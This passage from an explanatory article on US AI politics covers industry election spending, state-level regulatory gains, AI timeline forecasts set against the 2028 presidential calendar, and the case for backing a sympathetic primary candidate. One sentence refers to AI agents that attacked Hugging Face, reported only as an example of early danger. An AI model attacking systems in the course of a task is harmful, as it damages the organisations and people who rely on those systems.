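Some of the industry's political spending has not achieved what it wanted. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. In South Carolina, it spent more than $4 million on a Republican Senate candidate who lost.

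The industry may not need many reliable allies, because blocking a bill takes much less support than passing one. Alex Jacquez, of the progressive group Groundwork Collective, expects legislators to fear angry voters more than the industry's spending. That seems plausible for a vote on data centres, which people can see from their homes. Voters are less likely to notice a senator weakening an audit requirement in committee, so the industry's spending could matter more there.

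Supporters of regulation gained more power in the states. Democrats won six more governorships, which gives them 30, and took attorney general's offices in five states, including Texas and Ohio. Governors can sign laws and attorneys general can bring lawsuits without Trump's consent.

### The political calendar and AI forecasts

In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI said it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The new Congress will have sat for 14 months by then, but the next president won't take office until ten months after that. The date is a company's target rather than an independent forecast, and OpenAI has an interest in impressing investors. Hobbhahn, who doesn't work for an AI developer, similarly told senators that leading companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years.

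The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. In the spring, METR measured the task length at which Claude Mythos Preview succeeds about half the time as at least 16 hours of a skilled person's work. If the doubling continued from 16 hours, AI systems would reach tasks that take a person a working year in the second half of 2028. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so even the starting point is uncertain.

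The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates. Its median expert expects artificial general intelligence by 2050, and its median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predictions, by 2047. Both dates assume that it arrives before 2100, which the median expert thinks is 80 per cent likely. The definition is also demanding, since AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

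| Date | Political event | AI target or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | New Congress sits | |
| Early 2028 | Presidential primaries begin | OpenAI's target for an automated researcher (March) |
| Late 2028 | Presidential election | AI completes year-long tasks, if the AI Futures pace continues |
| January 2029 | New president takes office | |
| 2047 to 2050 | Five more presidential elections held by 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute's two medians |

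These dates refer to different achievements, so they conflict less than they seem to. An AI system could automate most AI research and still be worse than a good lawyer at legal work. It could also be dangerous, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face were, long before it matched the best professionals in every field. The 2050 median is therefore weak evidence that governments have 24 years to prepare.

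The oil spill law, signed 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill, is a rough guide to how long an AI law might take. If Congress responded as quickly to the July break-in, it would have a law by December 2027, three months before OpenAI's target, though companies might then get more time to comply. If the 17 months started only when a president took office in January 2029, the law would be signed in June 2030.

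Someone who expects dangerous AI before 2029 should therefore concentrate on what is possible under Trump, such as state laws, provisions in the defence bill, outside evaluators working within companies, and technical safeguards that companies can adopt quickly. They should also prepare executive measures in case another model alarms officials as Mythos did. Training a generation of civil servants or rebuilding support for a treaty would probably take too long.

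If dangerous AI is more likely to arrive in the 2030s or later, those slower projects become much more valuable, and so does protecting courts and elections. Advocates would also have time to learn from early laws and correct them. There would be less reason to rush a detailed law through in 2027, because its definitions might be out of date by the time people needed them. Better incident reporting and a well-staffed testing centre are useful whether dangerous AI arrives early or late.

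### The case for the 2028 primaries

Herd argues that the most useful thing many people can do is help elect a president, from either party, who sincerely worries about AI. The president can act faster than Congress and already has considerable powers over AI companies. Herd expects general election candidates to promise caution whatever they believe, because the public is worried. The primaries would therefore be voters' best chance to choose a sincere candidate, and advocates would have until the end of 2027 to find or persuade one.

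The argument depends on AI becoming more important to voters. Herd accepts that it isn't important enough now, but points out that opinion changed very quickly just before the COVID-19 lockdowns. Job losses or an attack that affected ordinary people might change it as quickly. Phil Aroneanu, whose group Irreplaceable campaigns to halt frontier AI development, also expects opposition to regulation to collapse suddenly. Nobody can say whether such a change will come before the primaries.

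The possible presidential candidates present another difficulty. One commenter notes that prediction markets put the chance of the next president being one of 10 to 20 well-known politicians at more than 80 per cent. According to the commenter, Vance has read a well-known scenario about dangerous AI but favours rapid development. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposes a moratorium on data centres that would severely slow the industry, but dismisses AI as a bubble. A candidate's policies can therefore be a poor guide to their beliefs. Herd replies that politicians who talk about a danger, and hire people who worry about it, often come to believe in it.

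The choice between working on the primaries and working on nearer laws also depends on when dangerous AI arrives. Suppose work on the primaries would do three times as much good as work on nearer laws if dangerous AI arrives after January 2029, but none if it arrives earlier. The primaries are then the better choice unless the chance of early arrival is above two-thirds. If they would do only one and a half times as much good, that threshold falls to one-third. Calling the primaries decisive therefore requires confidence about both how fast AI will progress and how much a sympathetic president would help.

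A president who took AI seriously might also use it to gain power. Herd considers this a valid concern but thinks the government will notice AI's potential anyway, which makes it more important to elect someone trustworthy. Voters would have to judge a candidate's trustworthiness separately from their views on AI, because someone who fears losing control of AI may still have little respect for courts.
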